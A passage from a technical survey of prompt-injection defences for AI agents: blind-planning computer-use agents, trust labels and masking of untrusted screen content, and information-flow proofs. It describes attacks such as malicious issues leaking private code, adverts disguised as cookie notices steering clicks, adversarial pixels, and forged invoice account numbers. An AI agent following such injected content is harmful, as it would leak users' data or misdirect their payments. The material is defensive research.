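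These agents need tools that supply labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add them to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This can stop an attack in which a stranger posts an issue on a public repository asking the agent to publish code from a private one. Once the agent has read the issue and the private code, its context is untrusted and private, so the policy forbids it to post publicly.

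The labels are coarse, however. A private repository may contain text that someone copied from outside, and the server would still label it trusted.

Microsoft also released a gateway that adds labels to other MCP servers. For each tool, a developer has to describe the output format, write a function that assigns labels, and choose or write a policy. As future work for its products, Microsoft lists finer labels within tool results, restricted answer types, and planners that take the policies into account. FIDES and PRUDENTIA already include these features in some form.

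## Can an agent operate a computer from a plan written before it sees the screen?

CaMeL's planner requires the format of each tool's output in advance, but a screen has no fixed format. Before the first screenshot, the planner has no information about whether a browser is open, where a button is or whether a cookie notice covers the page.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose planner never sees the screen. They argue that although a computer can be in endlessly many states, only a few are likely at any step, so the planner can list these beforehand and write a response to each.

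### Writing the plan blind

As in CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program and an interpreter runs it. Whenever the program needs to know something about the screen, it queries a quarantined vision-language model, which receives the screenshot. Three functions do most of this work:

- `summarize_screenshot` returns a short description of whatever the plan asks about.
- `find` takes a description of a button or field and returns its coordinates.
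- `verify_hypothesis` takes a description of the screen and a statement, such as "a cookie notice is visible". A quarantined language model compares the two and answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the program's `if` statements use the answer to select a branch that the planner has already written.

Other functions read the accessibility tree, which can locate small elements more precisely than the vision model.

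The team's planning method, NOVA, tells the planner to arrange every step in the same order. The plan first collects information about the screen, then checks an assumption about it, and only then clicks or types. Suppose the agent has no `pay` tool and has to pay the invoice through the bank's website. A simplified plan might be:

```
view = summarize_screenshot("What is open?")
if verify_hypothesis(view, "an email shows an invoice") != "OK":
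    stop("No invoice is open.")

account = summarize_screenshot("The account number to pay")
amount  = summarize_screenshot("The amount due")

click(find("the window with the bank's website"))
view = summarize_screenshot("What does the front window show?")
if verify_hypothesis(view, "a cookie notice covers the page") == "OK":
    click(find("the button that accepts cookies"))
if verify_hypothesis(view, "a payment form is open") != "OK":
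    click(find("the link that starts a new payment"))

click(find("the account field"))
type(account)
click(find("the amount field"))
type(amount)
click(find("the button that sends the payment"))
```

As with typed tools, the email can't add a step but still supplies the account number and the amount. On a screen, the quarantined model's answers also determine where each click lands.

A reliable plan needs many more lines. It should try another description if `find` returns nothing, and check that the screen changed after a click. Foerster and colleagues put such routines into the planner's standing instructions, along with ways to handle cookie notices and detect an open browser, so that the planner could concentrate on the task. They also added a check on `find`, because vision models trained to operate computers sometimes return the position for a later step. A second model compares the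 request with the vision model's stated reasoning and rejects the coordinates if the two don't match.

### How large the plans become

The team compared these plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where the agent has typed tools. The screen tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo, typed tools | OSWorld, generic instructions | OSWorld, NOVA |
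|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of a NOVA plan consists of fallbacks that don't run in a given run of the task, but they are worth including. With three attempts at each of 60 tasks, the agent completed 35 tasks using NOVA and 11 using generic instructions, which also lacked `verify_hypothesis`. Plans without fallbacks succeeded mostly on short jobs such as changing a font size, because one unexpected window was enough to make longer ones fail.

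The branches also depended on different kinds of values. On AgentDojo, 79 percent of branch conditions used only values that the plan had set, such as a loop counter. With NOVA, only 9 percent did, and about 24 of the 40 branches in an average plan depended on what a quarantined model reported. The extra branches make the agent more capable, but at each of those 24, untrusted content can affect what the agent does next.

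### What the agent completed on OSWorld

Foerster and colleagues report that a small open model improved by up to 19 percent and a large one retained up to 57 percent of its performance. In both cases, the isolated agent had several attempts. The table shows the underlying counts, excluding the 30 of OSWorld's 369 tasks that have no automatic check.

| Vision model | Tasks tested | Solved without isolation, one attempt | Solved with isolation, one attempt | Solved with isolation, several attempts |
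|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | all 339 | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) in three |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | the 60 it had solved | 60, by selection | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) in five |
| OpenCUA-32B | the 76 it had solved | 76, by selection | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) in five |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the 109 it had solved | 109, by selection | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) in five |

The 19 percent improvement comes from comparing three attempts by the isolated UI-TARS agent with one attempt by the undefended agent. Both scores include the 30 uncheckable tasks as successes, which is the benchmark's default. On that basis, the isolated agent solved 29.0 percent of the 369 tasks and the undefended agent solved 24.4 percent. With one attempt each, the isolated agent solved nine fewer tasks, even though a frontier model wrote its plans and the undefended agent had only the 7-billion-parameter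 model.

The 57 percent is the share of the 109 tasks solved by the undefended Claude that the isolated version also solved within five attempts. It solved 28 percent on the first attempt. The team had limited the undefended Claude to 15 steps per task, which lowered its overall score to 37.7 percent, from a published 58.1 percent with 50 steps, so the 109 tasks are probably among the shorter ones. The isolated Claude might have solved tasks outside the 109, but the team didn't test it on them.

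Counting several attempts assumes that something can identify the successful one, as the benchmark's grading script does. A user who wants to pay an invoice has no such script, and an earlier attempt may already have sent the money to the wrong account. The single-attempt figures are therefore a better guide to how well the design would work for that user.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. On the same 60 tasks, the numbers solved with the three vision models differed by at most two after five attempts. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 as planner solved 12 and Grok-4 solved 10, while seven other models solved between 4 and 6. One task began on drugs.com and required the agent to browse "the natural products database", which is a few menus deep on that site. Gemini 3 Pro's plan was to return to a search engine and search for other databases by name.

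FIDES can also work with a screen, but its planner has to read some of the results to choose a branch. The team's version therefore lets the planner read yes-or-no answers, with limits on the number of steps and on how often it may reuse a variable. It completed 20 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five attempts, about the same as CaMeL. On the 17-task set, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version, because it sends the planner the whole history at every step.

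### A later rerun

Seip and colleagues reran the CaMeL version as a baseline for their own agent, and it did much worse. It completed 8.3 percent of 36 OSWorld tasks, while an undefended agent completed 58.3 percent. Each figure was the same whether the agent used Qwen3.8-27B or GPT-5.6 Luna.

The two tests differed in several ways. The 36 tasks had not been selected for earlier success, and 14 of them involved more than one application. Such tasks are hard for a blind planner. In the original test on all tasks, the isolated UI-TARS agent solved only 11 of 100 multi-application tasks within three attempts. Seip and colleagues also reported the average of single attempts, and used different planners and their own test software and instructions.

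The closest original figure is 15.0 percent, which the isolated UI-TARS agent scored with one attempt at every checkable task. The later result of 8.3 percent is lower by only two or three tasks out of 36. The undefended agents differ far more, at 17.7 and 58.3 percent, and the later one had a stronger model and up to 50 steps. The gap between isolated and undefended agents therefore widened mostly because the undefended agents improved.

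Foerster and colleagues expected blind planning to improve as models got better at reasoning. The rerun shows no sign of this improvement yet, but neither model it used for planning is among the strongest current ones.

Other tests by Seip and colleagues suggest why the blind planner struggled. They gave the agents 65 tasks on a forum, a file-sharing site and a chat service, and varied how much the user's instruction revealed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the blind planner completed 64.0 percent of tasks when the instruction stated both the procedure and the exact value to use. It completed 7.7 percent when the instruction only described the goal, and none when the value appeared only on the screen. The undefended agent completed at least 92.9 percent of the tasks in each group.

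Some failures were simple. In one run, the plan contained the right command for installing a plugin, which the planner had learned in training, but the keystrokes went into the desktop's search box instead of a terminal. In another, the planner guessed the name of a file that didn't exist.

No planted attack succeeded against the blind planner in any of these tests. This is good evidence of security on the 42 tasks that the agent could finish without reading the attack, because it completed 61.1 percent of them with one model and 73.8 percent with the other. The evidence is weaker for the 78 tasks in which the attacker supplied a false value, such as a lookalike email address. The design doesn't prevent such attacks, but the agent completed only 18.8 and 29.5 percent of these tasks with the two models, so it may often have failed before the false value could do harm.

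### Steering a run down a permitted branch

The blind plan guarantees less on a screen than with typed tools. The plan fixes when a click happens, but the quarantined model supplies the position, and that model's descriptions determine which branches run. An attacker who makes the model misread the screen can therefore send the run down a valid branch that the attacker prefers. Foerster and colleagues call this implicit flow *branch steering*.

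The demonstration used an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Almost every plan for a browser task includes a routine that looks for such a notice and clicks its button, so the attacker can predict this step without knowing much about the task. The click took the agent to a page the attacker had chosen. Each call to `find` searches whatever page is open at the time, so the plan could not detect that the notice belonged to an advertisement.

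The team tested two checks on the quarantined model's answers. In the page-structure check, a separate model receives the DOM and judges whether the proposed click fits the request. In the second-model check, another vision model, from a different company, compares the answer with the screenshot. The team tried the first check on an ordinary image advertisement and the second on an advertisement that can contain its own HTML.

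| Result | Page-structure check | Second-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 6 of 10 runs | 5 of 10 runs |
| Harmless browser tasks flagged within five attempts | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Other harmless tasks flagged within five attempts | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Neither check comes close to a guarantee, though the samples are small. Ordinary advertisements carry a label in the DOM that identifies them, but an advertiser who controls the HTML can replace it with the label for a cookie notice. All the false alarms on browser tasks came from real cookie notices. With both checks on, the agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

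A second attack used an advertisement with altered pixels. On one page, it made the vision model select a link to a particular drug instead of the database the user had asked for, and the model output a plausible reason for the selection. The attack evaded both checks even when the team set them to allow many false alarms, but it required access to the vision model's weights.

The damage an attacker can do depends on what the plan already contains. Sending the agent to another website takes one wrong answer from `find`. To redirect a payment, the attacker needs a plan that includes a payment, a user who is signed in to the bank, and at least two false answers that agree with each other, for instance about the recipient's field and the confirm button. The invoice plan is easier to exploit because it takes the account number from the email, so a sender can redirect the payment by writing a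 false number in the invoice, even if the vision model makes no mistakes.

### Why a policy on clicks is hard to write

With typed tools, a CaMeL policy on `pay` could catch that false account number. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out of their agent. The invoice plan ends with `click(x, y)`, so a policy could check only the screen coordinates, which don't show that the click sends money.

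A policy would first have to translate the coordinates into an action such as "send this payment". If a vision model does the translation, the attacker can try to deceive that model as well. A rule that blocks every click whose coordinates depend on untrusted data would be safe, but it would stop the plan at its first `find`, since the coordinates come from a model that has read the whole screen.

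*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the interface is the main obstacle to planning ahead on the web. It proposes giving the planner named functions for each website, such as `search_products(query)`, with documented inputs and effects. Some functions would contact the site's server directly. Others would operate the browser through steps a developer has written and checked, so no vision model would choose where to click.

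Six annotators examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They judged that a planner could write a program in advance for every task if it could call functions covering everything the sites can do. For 81 percent of the tasks, they judged that the program wouldn't need a language model while it ran. These figures are the annotators' judgments, not results from an agent, and real interfaces offer far fewer functions than the annotators assumed. WebArena's forum software has only 16, which cover 33 percent of the forum tasks.

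The same group then built the missing functions by hand for four of the sites. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that their agent, Baya, completed an average of 77.8 percent of 581 tasks across three models. An agent that chose each step from the live page completed 55.1 percent with the browser alone and 66.7 percent when it could also use Baya's functions. None of the 84 planted attacks succeeded against Baya with any of the three models in the security test.

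WebArena and OSWorld are different benchmarks, so these percentages don't measure how much the functions would help the OSWorld agent. They do show that an agent can plan ahead without completing fewer tasks when the planner knows what its actions do. But the benefit varied. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya led the better of the two step-by-step agents by only 2.4 points, and on the shop administration site it did worse than the agent that had both the browser and the functions. One click on a button such as "Reorder" can do what takes a program half a dozen calls.

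When a program fails, Baya lets the planner write a new one up to three times, but shows it only error messages from the trusted functions, with no content from the site. This feedback is much narrower than in CaMeL's retry loop, though whether an error occurs can still depend on untrusted data. Chow and colleagues don't try to prevent false values from changing the outcome, so a dishonest seller could still get the agent to buy the wrong product.

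The approach also requires a developer to prepare every site in advance and update the functions when the site changes. An average task took 327 seconds and cost about 70 cents, compared with 60 seconds and 16 cents for the agent that used only the browser. Piet and colleagues consider step-by-step agents the better choice for sites that change often, open-ended exploration and tasks that span many sites. The approach is even harder to apply to desktop programs that offer only a graphical interface, because they have no server requests that a developer could wrap in named functions.

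## Can the trusted parts of a screen be told from the untrusted?

Much of what the blind planner couldn't see was harmless. A bank supplies its own menus and a mail program supplies its own buttons, and a stranger who sends an email can't change them. If a system could find the strangers' text on a screen, it could hide that text from the planner and leave the menus and buttons visible. The planner could then look at the screen before each click without letting untrusted text into its context.

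### Records of who wrote what

A screenshot alone doesn't show who wrote its contents. An email can contain an image that matches a bank's payment form pixel for pixel, so a model that judged trust by appearance could trust an attacker's copy. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that software that reads only pixels can help establish afterwards what an agent clicked, but can't assign trust labels while the agent works. To assign them, the software must also match screen coordinates with the DOM or the operating system's window records. Otherwise, it has to treat the whole screen as untrusted.

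A computer keeps several records that help, and each has gaps.

| Record | What it establishes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Web origin | which server sent a page or an embedded frame | the same server also sends its users' comments |
| DOM | which page element holds a piece of text | it describes the layout, not the author |
| Accessibility tree | the role and position of each item, in desktop programs too | items may be missing or in the wrong place |
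| Window ownership | which program drew a window | the program also displays strangers' documents |
| File metadata | whether the user created a file or downloaded it | the user may have pasted in someone else's text |

Only the web origin was designed as a security boundary. The others exist for layout, screen readers or housekeeping, so a labelling system has to infer from them who controls the content.

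### Limiting the agent to relevant origins

An *origin* is roughly the address of the server that a page came from. Browsers don't let a page from one origin read a page from another, even when one embeds the other in a frame. An agent that reads the whole window can carry data across this boundary.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's response, Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant. The agent may read from some of these and click and type only on others. Chrome withholds any frame whose origin is unrelated to the task, so an advertisement from an outside server would never reach the model.

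The first version tracked only the origins on which the agent could act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. Chrome's agent read frames from other origins, as did Claude for Chrome, Perplexity Comet and the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas. In Atlas, a malicious page could use the agent to steal the contents of an embedded frame, and a malicious frame could steal from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Chrome judges relevance and how well that judgement would withstand malicious input.

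Even complete origin sets couldn't separate a shop's "Buy" button from its customer reviews, because the shop's server sends both. Telling them apart requires labels within the page.

### Hiding what the site's owner marks

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, propose that the site's owner supply these labels. The owner marks each element whose content it can't vouch for, such as a review or another company's listing. A script replaces the marked elements with placeholders such as `merchant-name:3` before the agent sees the page, and does the same for any the page adds later. The agent still sees the layout and the buttons, so it can plan one step at a time.

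The agent learns about a hidden element by asking a quarantined model a question and specifying the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or one option from a list. As with the restricted types in FIDES, the answer may be false but can't contain a sentence of instructions.

The team built ten test sites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the tasks required information from hidden elements. Masking preserved task completion in both halves with each of three models. It raised the typical cost by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, but about 15 percent of tasks became cheaper. The team attributes this to less clutter on the page.

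The team also labelled GitLab, a widely used platform for software projects, by hand and tested 41 types of task from WebArena. Masking blocked a few tasks that needed free text, such as naming the person who had contributed most to a project. The agents could complete these tasks when they were allowed to request text and have the user approve it, but safety then depends on how carefully the user checks the text.

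The team strengthened the attacks in WASP and changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the text containing the attack. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 17 percent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 8 percent with a defensive prompt and none with masking. When the team deliberately left the element containing the attack unmasked, 6 percent succeeded. Masking can't protect against text it leaves visible, so this low figure reflects the model's own resistance, perhaps helped by a warning in its instructions.

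Owners could write these labels with little effort. On each of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, 15 to 30 *selectors* (patterns that match page elements) covered all the untrusted content. But there is no standard for such labels yet, so Nikolić and colleagues also tried having Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer them. They replaced all the text on a page with its length, so that the model could not read anything an attacker had written, and asked for selectors based on the remaining structure. A comment section usually has recognizable elements and class names even without its words.

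The model missed none of the hand-labeled types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7 percent on Booking.com and about 10 percent on GitLab. This is good agreement for a first attempt, but each missed type counts only once, even if it appears in hundreds of comments.

### Hiding everything that no rule reveals

Seip and colleagues reverse the default in SA-CUA, their agent for websites and desktop programs. SA-CUA blacks out all displayed content and reveals only what a rule identifies as trusted. A missing rule then hides a button instead of exposing a stranger's text.

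A language model writes the rules in advance, in four steps:

1. From the site's address and category alone, it describes who runs the site and where other people can add content.
2. It receives an accessibility tree with all the text removed and proposes containers to trust, such as the navigation bar.
3. It revises the rules after software reports how many items each one covers.
4. It reads the text that each rule would reveal and drops the rule if anyone but the site's operator wrote any of it.

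SA-CUA stores the rules for each page template, so all posts in a forum can share one set. When the agent opens a page, ordinary code applies the stored rules to the current tree and paints over everything they don't select. The planner receives only the resulting picture, not the tree, so text hidden in the page's structure can't mislead it as it misled the models in earlier tests.

In desktop programs, SA-CUA treats the toolbars as trusted but not the document. In a mail program, for example, it hides the message and leaves the menus visible. Files the user created also stay visible. It masks a terminal window only once a command prints something the user didn't write, such as downloaded text.

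The mask also lets a policy check whether the agent's click is in a trusted region. SA-CUA refuses clicks in masked regions and refuses most keystrokes while a masked field is active. The agent can still query a quarantined model about hidden content, and an endorsement procedure can release a value or a control after checking it against an independent source.

### Testing the labels

To measure how accurate the labels were, Seip and colleagues labelled 160 captures by hand, from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs. The captures contained 20,744 visible items, of which 8,515 were untrusted. About a quarter of the untrusted items were short values, such as dates and prices, that can't carry an instruction. The rest were free text, and the most important measure is how much of that text stayed visible.

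SA-CUA's rules left none of it visible, either on the web or in desktop programs. The table compares these rules with the labels that Untrusted Content Masking infers, using only the 115 web captures because that method works only in a browser.

| Model that proposed the labels | Method | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted items masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0.0% | 76.9% |
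| Qwen3.8-27B | Untrusted Content Masking | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SA-CUA | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Untrusted Content Masking | 36.7% | 4.7% |

These miss rates are much higher than the ones Nikolić and colleagues found, partly because the two teams measured different things. Seip and colleagues counted individual items instead of types of element, used other models and more sites, and had to convert the selectors into areas of the screen. They also compared their own method only with the fallback version of Untrusted Content Masking, so the result doesn't apply to labels written by a site's owner, where the method's guarantee applies.

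The teams also define untrusted content differently. Nikolić and colleagues treat content as untrusted if the owner can't vouch for it, and their instructions to the model exclude counts and scores that the platform calculates. Seip and colleagues treat content as untrusted if anyone but the operator can change what it displays. Under that rule, the number of open issues is untrusted because a stranger can raise it by filing one, and the time of a post is untrusted because the author chose when to post. This difference probably explains much of why Untrusted Content Masking left about 94 percent of the short untrusted values visible. It explains less of the gap in free text, because both definitions cover comments and reviews.

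SA-CUA's zero is encouraging, but one rule often covers many items on a page, so the test contains far fewer independent cases than items. The result also depended on choosing the right rules for each page. Rules from the same template leaked nothing, but rules from a different template on the same site made 4.8 percent of the untrusted free text visible.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rules would have exposed six pieces of untrusted free text without the fourth step in writing them. Seip and colleagues consider this step safe against manipulation because it can only remove trust. However, the model reads the page's text during this step, so an attacker could try to persuade it to keep a faulty rule that it would otherwise have dropped. This would help the attacker only where an earlier step had made a mistake.

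### What each kind of error costs

Untrusted text that stays visible can influence every later action. An average error rate is a poor measure of this risk, because an attacker can look for the one field the labeling missed and write there. Seip and colleagues therefore aim for no misses.

If a system masks a trusted item, the agent usually loses some ability to do its job. It may be unable to find a button, or it may need extra steps to have the button revealed. At an error rate of 56 to 77 percent, this loss is large, though it was smaller for the stronger model. Over-masking can occasionally affect safety too, for instance if it hides the bank's warning that a payment can't be reversed.

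An attacker can cause some over-masking. SA-CUA masks a trusted item if any text of four or more characters in it also appears in an untrusted item, so that a site can't make a stranger's words look trusted by repeating them. An attacker could therefore hide a button from the planner by writing its label in a comment. The planner still wouldn't see the comment's text, but the attacker would have influenced what the agent could do.

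### Labelling the controls as well as the text

A system can limit what the agent may do after reading text, rather than relying entirely on hiding it. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) labels each button, link and field by the chain of page elements that contains it. For example, an "Add to cart" button might be in a product panel within the main section of the page. A language model receives the user's task and this chain, but nothing else from the page, and decides whether the task requires the button. A malicious review elsewhere on the page therefore can't influence the decision.

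A second check handles strangers' text within the chain itself. It works down from the top of the page and fixes the label of each element before revealing the next. At a sign such as the heading "Reviews" or the class name `review-card`, it labels everything below as user content without reading it. No element can be more trusted than the one that contains it. The result of each check is a permission, and the stricter one applies:

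```
permission(element) = min(permission from the task check,
                          permission from the check of the chain)
```

Prismata removes untrusted content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. Ordinary code checks each action against these permissions before the browser carries it out. If an attacker corrupts a label, the damage is limited to elements whose chains contain the attacker's text.

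To find out how often that could happen, Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 web pages. Only 1,086 of them, or 1.2 percent, contained a control that an agent could click or fill in. In 94 of these, no warning sign came before the control. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 make up 0.017 percent of all the pieces examined. Attackers can choose where to write, however, so that low percentage is only limited reassurance, and 8.7 percent of the pieces with a control had no warning sign before it. Language models did most of the labelling, so the counts include their errors.

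In tests on WebArena with GPT-5.4 mini, Prismata reduced the average success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6 percent of tasks with Prismata and 29.9 percent without it. In a separate check on 20 pages, a security expert reviewed the elements that six labelling models left available to the agent, and agreed with at least 93 percent of each model's choices. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong label on an important element could still let an attack through.

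Prismata guarantees less than hiding all untrusted text would. If a user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read the reviews. A malicious review can't make the agent reset the user's password if the reset button is disabled, but it can affect which tie the agent buys. Prismata also handles only text, in the form of a filtered accessibility tree. Villa and colleagues suggest that the same permissions could be mapped onto a screenshot, but they haven't built this, and the system still doesn't protect against altered images.

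### When the tree and the picture disagree

Labels for a screenshot depend on matching the page's structure to the right pixels, and Seip and colleagues found many cases where this matching fails. Booking.com leaves the visible price out of its accessibility tree and puts a copy for screen readers in a collapsed element beside it. Amazon's tree places a grid of products under a legal notice that is elsewhere on the page. LibreOffice, an office suite, reports positions for most of its controls that are too high by the height of its menu bar.

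Such mistakes can create security holes. If a system trusted Amazon's legal notice and everything beneath it in the tree, it would also trust the sellers' product descriptions. SA-CUA therefore passes trust down only to items that lie within the container's area on the screen. When a trusted and an untrusted item from separate parts of the tree overlap, the mask covers both. Anything on the screen that has no entry in the tree stays hidden, which is safe but makes the agent much less useful in programs with poor accessibility support.

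In *Screenshots Are Not State*, Abrich (2026) adds checks just before an action that saves or submits something. The software tests whether another element covers the target, isolates overlays injected into the page, and flags *canvas* elements, in which a program draws its own picture without providing any structure for the picture's contents. Abrich notes that a screenshot omits unopened tabs, closed folders and saved records that no view displays. A correct label on a "Save" button therefore doesn't establish what the click will save.

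### When the screen changes before the click

A correct label can also become wrong before the agent acts, because the page may change after the system captures the screen. Suppose a late-loading advertisement pushes a trusted button down the page. A click on the button's old coordinates would pass a check against the old mask but land on the advertisement.

Prismata avoids this error by clicking on an identified element instead of a point. Content that appears after the capture has no identifier, so the agent can't select it until the next step, when Prismata labels the page again. A known element could still change its function before the click. Villa and colleagues argue that every agent working from a captured page has this problem and that their system doesn't make it worse. Their argument holds for the agent's reliability, but a security check also requires that the element the system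 checked be the one that receives the click.

A system that uses coordinates could reread the element under the pointer immediately before clicking and cancel if it had changed. The checks in Abrich's software take less than five milliseconds, so rereading the element need not slow the agent much. This would shorten the time in which the element could change unnoticed before the click, but eliminating it would require the browser or operating system to check the target and deliver the click as one operation.

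### Sites that lie about their own content

All of these labels within the page assume that the site's owner is honest. A dishonest owner could mark an attack as trusted, or place it in an element with the class name of a navigation bar. Nikolić and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable and suggest a list of approved domains, since about 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic. SA-CUA likewise requires the user to approve domains and email contacts in advance. For sites that haven't been approved, the safe choice is to treat the whole page as untrusted.

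An honest site must also prevent its users from changing the structure that the labels depend on. SA-CUA automatically reveals cookie notices that it recognizes by their identifiers, on the assumption that only the site's operator can set them. In the attack described in the previous section, an advertiser supplied its own HTML and labeled an advertisement as a cookie notice. On a site that allowed this, SA-CUA could automatically reveal the advertisement and permit clicks on it.

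### Region labels on the unpaid invoice

In the invoice example, one label for the whole screenshot blocked every click. With a separate label for each part, the system can hide the email from the planner and leave the rest visible. If it also hides the balance, the planner's context is both trusted and public. SA-CUA doesn't protect secrecy, so hiding the balance would require another set of labels.

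The table applies the integrity and secrecy policies described earlier. It assumes that the planner can pass the account number and amount to `pay` as variables without seeing them.

| Proposed action | One label for the screen | Email hidden | Email and balance hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the bank's window | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Type "Thank you" in the reply | blocked | blocked: the supplier may not read the balance | allowed |
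| Pay the account named in the email | blocked | blocked: the account number is untrusted | blocked: the account number is untrusted |

A real screen would need finer divisions. The mail program's message list contains names and subject lines that strangers chose. The bank's window isn't wholly trusted either, because other people can write the references on incoming payments. The test bank built by Nikolić and colleagues hides merchants' names for a similar reason.

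Labels on regions thus remove both cases of overtainting, but they can't release the payment.

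## What do untrusted data still control through the agent's decisions?

Region labels and hidden variables keep untrusted text away from the planner, but most tasks still need some information from that text. Before the agent pays the invoice, for example, it must check whether the email contains one. The sender determines the answer and therefore influences what the agent does next, even if none of the email's text reaches the planner. This influence is called an implicit flow. Some published systems ignore implicit flows, some forbid them, and one recent system allows a limited amount.

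### What explicit secrecy permits

FIDES ignores them when it protects secrets. Costa and colleagues show that its label checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which they define by the effect of a run on stored data. Take any part of a run that starts from data `d1`, and let `g` be the combined effect of the steps it took. For any other data `d2`:

```
if    public(d1) = public(d2)
then  public(g(d1)) = public(g(d2))
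```

The same `g` appears on both sides. Noninterference would instead run the agent afresh from `d2`, where it might take different steps. The difference matters as soon as a secret selects a branch:

```
if balance >= 900:
    send(supplier, "We will pay today")
else:
    send(supplier, "We will pay next month")
```

With a balance of 1,000, the agent takes the first branch, so `g` puts "We will pay today" in the supplier's inbox. Applying that `g` to data with a balance of 10 puts the same message there, so the condition holds, as it does for the second branch. But the supplier learns from the message whether the balance is at least 900, so the program fails noninterference.

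The formal definition has another gap because it treats the conversation as part of the program rather than as data. If one tool returns the balance and the model writes that number into its next call, the number enters `g` as a fixed argument, and the copy satisfies the formula. FIDES's label checks still catch the copy because the argument carries the balance's label. Data and control are usually interchangeable in a conversation with a language model, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that explicit secrecy is weakest where this is so.

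Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because enforcing it would essentially forbid any call that writes to a public place after a call that may have read a secret. The matching rule for integrity would forbid consequential calls after the agent has read anything untrusted. The basic planner already enforces that rule, and as a result it failed most of the banking and messaging tasks.

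But FIDES can avoid this objection by keeping untrusted data in variables, where they can't influence which call the planner chooses. Consequential calls can then follow an untrusted read. Hiding secrets would work the same way, since a planner that never reads the balance can't reveal it through its choices. In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid data only to protect integrity. Their objection therefore applies to planners that read the restricted data, and to tasks that require them to.

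Ignoring implicit flows is also riskier for integrity than for secrecy. A single decision that depends on a secret usually reveals very little of it, but an attacker can complete an attack by influencing just one decision, such as whether the agent clicks "Forward".

Labels can miss such influence if they mark too much data as trusted. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines but showed the model the amounts and dates, which the test treated as trusted. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without violating any policy. An outsider who could cause a large transaction could also trigger the password change.

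### A proof of noninterference for conversations

Garby and colleagues set out to prove noninterference for agents in general. Their LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents, labels the conversation with the model as well as ordinary values. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of all messages sent in it.

The language has three main operations on conversations. `@` sends a prompt and returns the model's reply, `fork` runs a step on a temporary copy of the conversation, and `clear` empties the conversation. To build a quarantined model, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy and ask about the email there. The answer carries the email's label, but the main conversation stays trusted. If a reply contains code, the code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, so it can't give its results a better label.

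The calculus also prevents the leak through a skipped write that the first section's taint tracker missed. If a program tries to send the model an extra message only when a secret is true, LLMbda stops the run at that message. If it raised the conversation's label instead, the label could reveal the secret.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL still has this gap because it raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. CaMeL also treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a string.

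Since a model's replies vary, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting states that differ only in an untrusted email, and consider only the trusted results. Each state gives a probability for every possible result, written μ(o) and ν(o). These can sum to less than 1, because some runs loop forever or stop at a failed check. The theorem guarantees that the two sets of probabilities are *compatible*, which is equivalent to:

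```
sum over all results o of max(μ(o), ν(o))  ≤  1
```

Suppose the agent pays or declines with probability 0.5 each after one email, but pays with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1 after another. The larger probability of paying is 0.9 and the larger probability of declining is 0.5. Their sum, 1.4, exceeds 1, so the email has interfered. Now suppose the agent pays with probability 0.5 after either email, declines with probability 0.3 after the second only, and otherwise produces no result. The sum is 0.8, so the theorem permits this difference. An observer could explain it by supposing that some of the unfinished runs after the first email would have declined.

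If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The team checked the proof by computer, and it applies directly to the interpreter that calls the model.

The proof holds even if the model is dishonest or ignores instructions, but it assumes that the probability of each reply depends only on the text of the current conversation. A hosted model that remembered other conversations would break this assumption, because a cleared copy would no longer be isolated. The proof treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, which the team lists as a limitation. Someone also still has to label the sources correctly.

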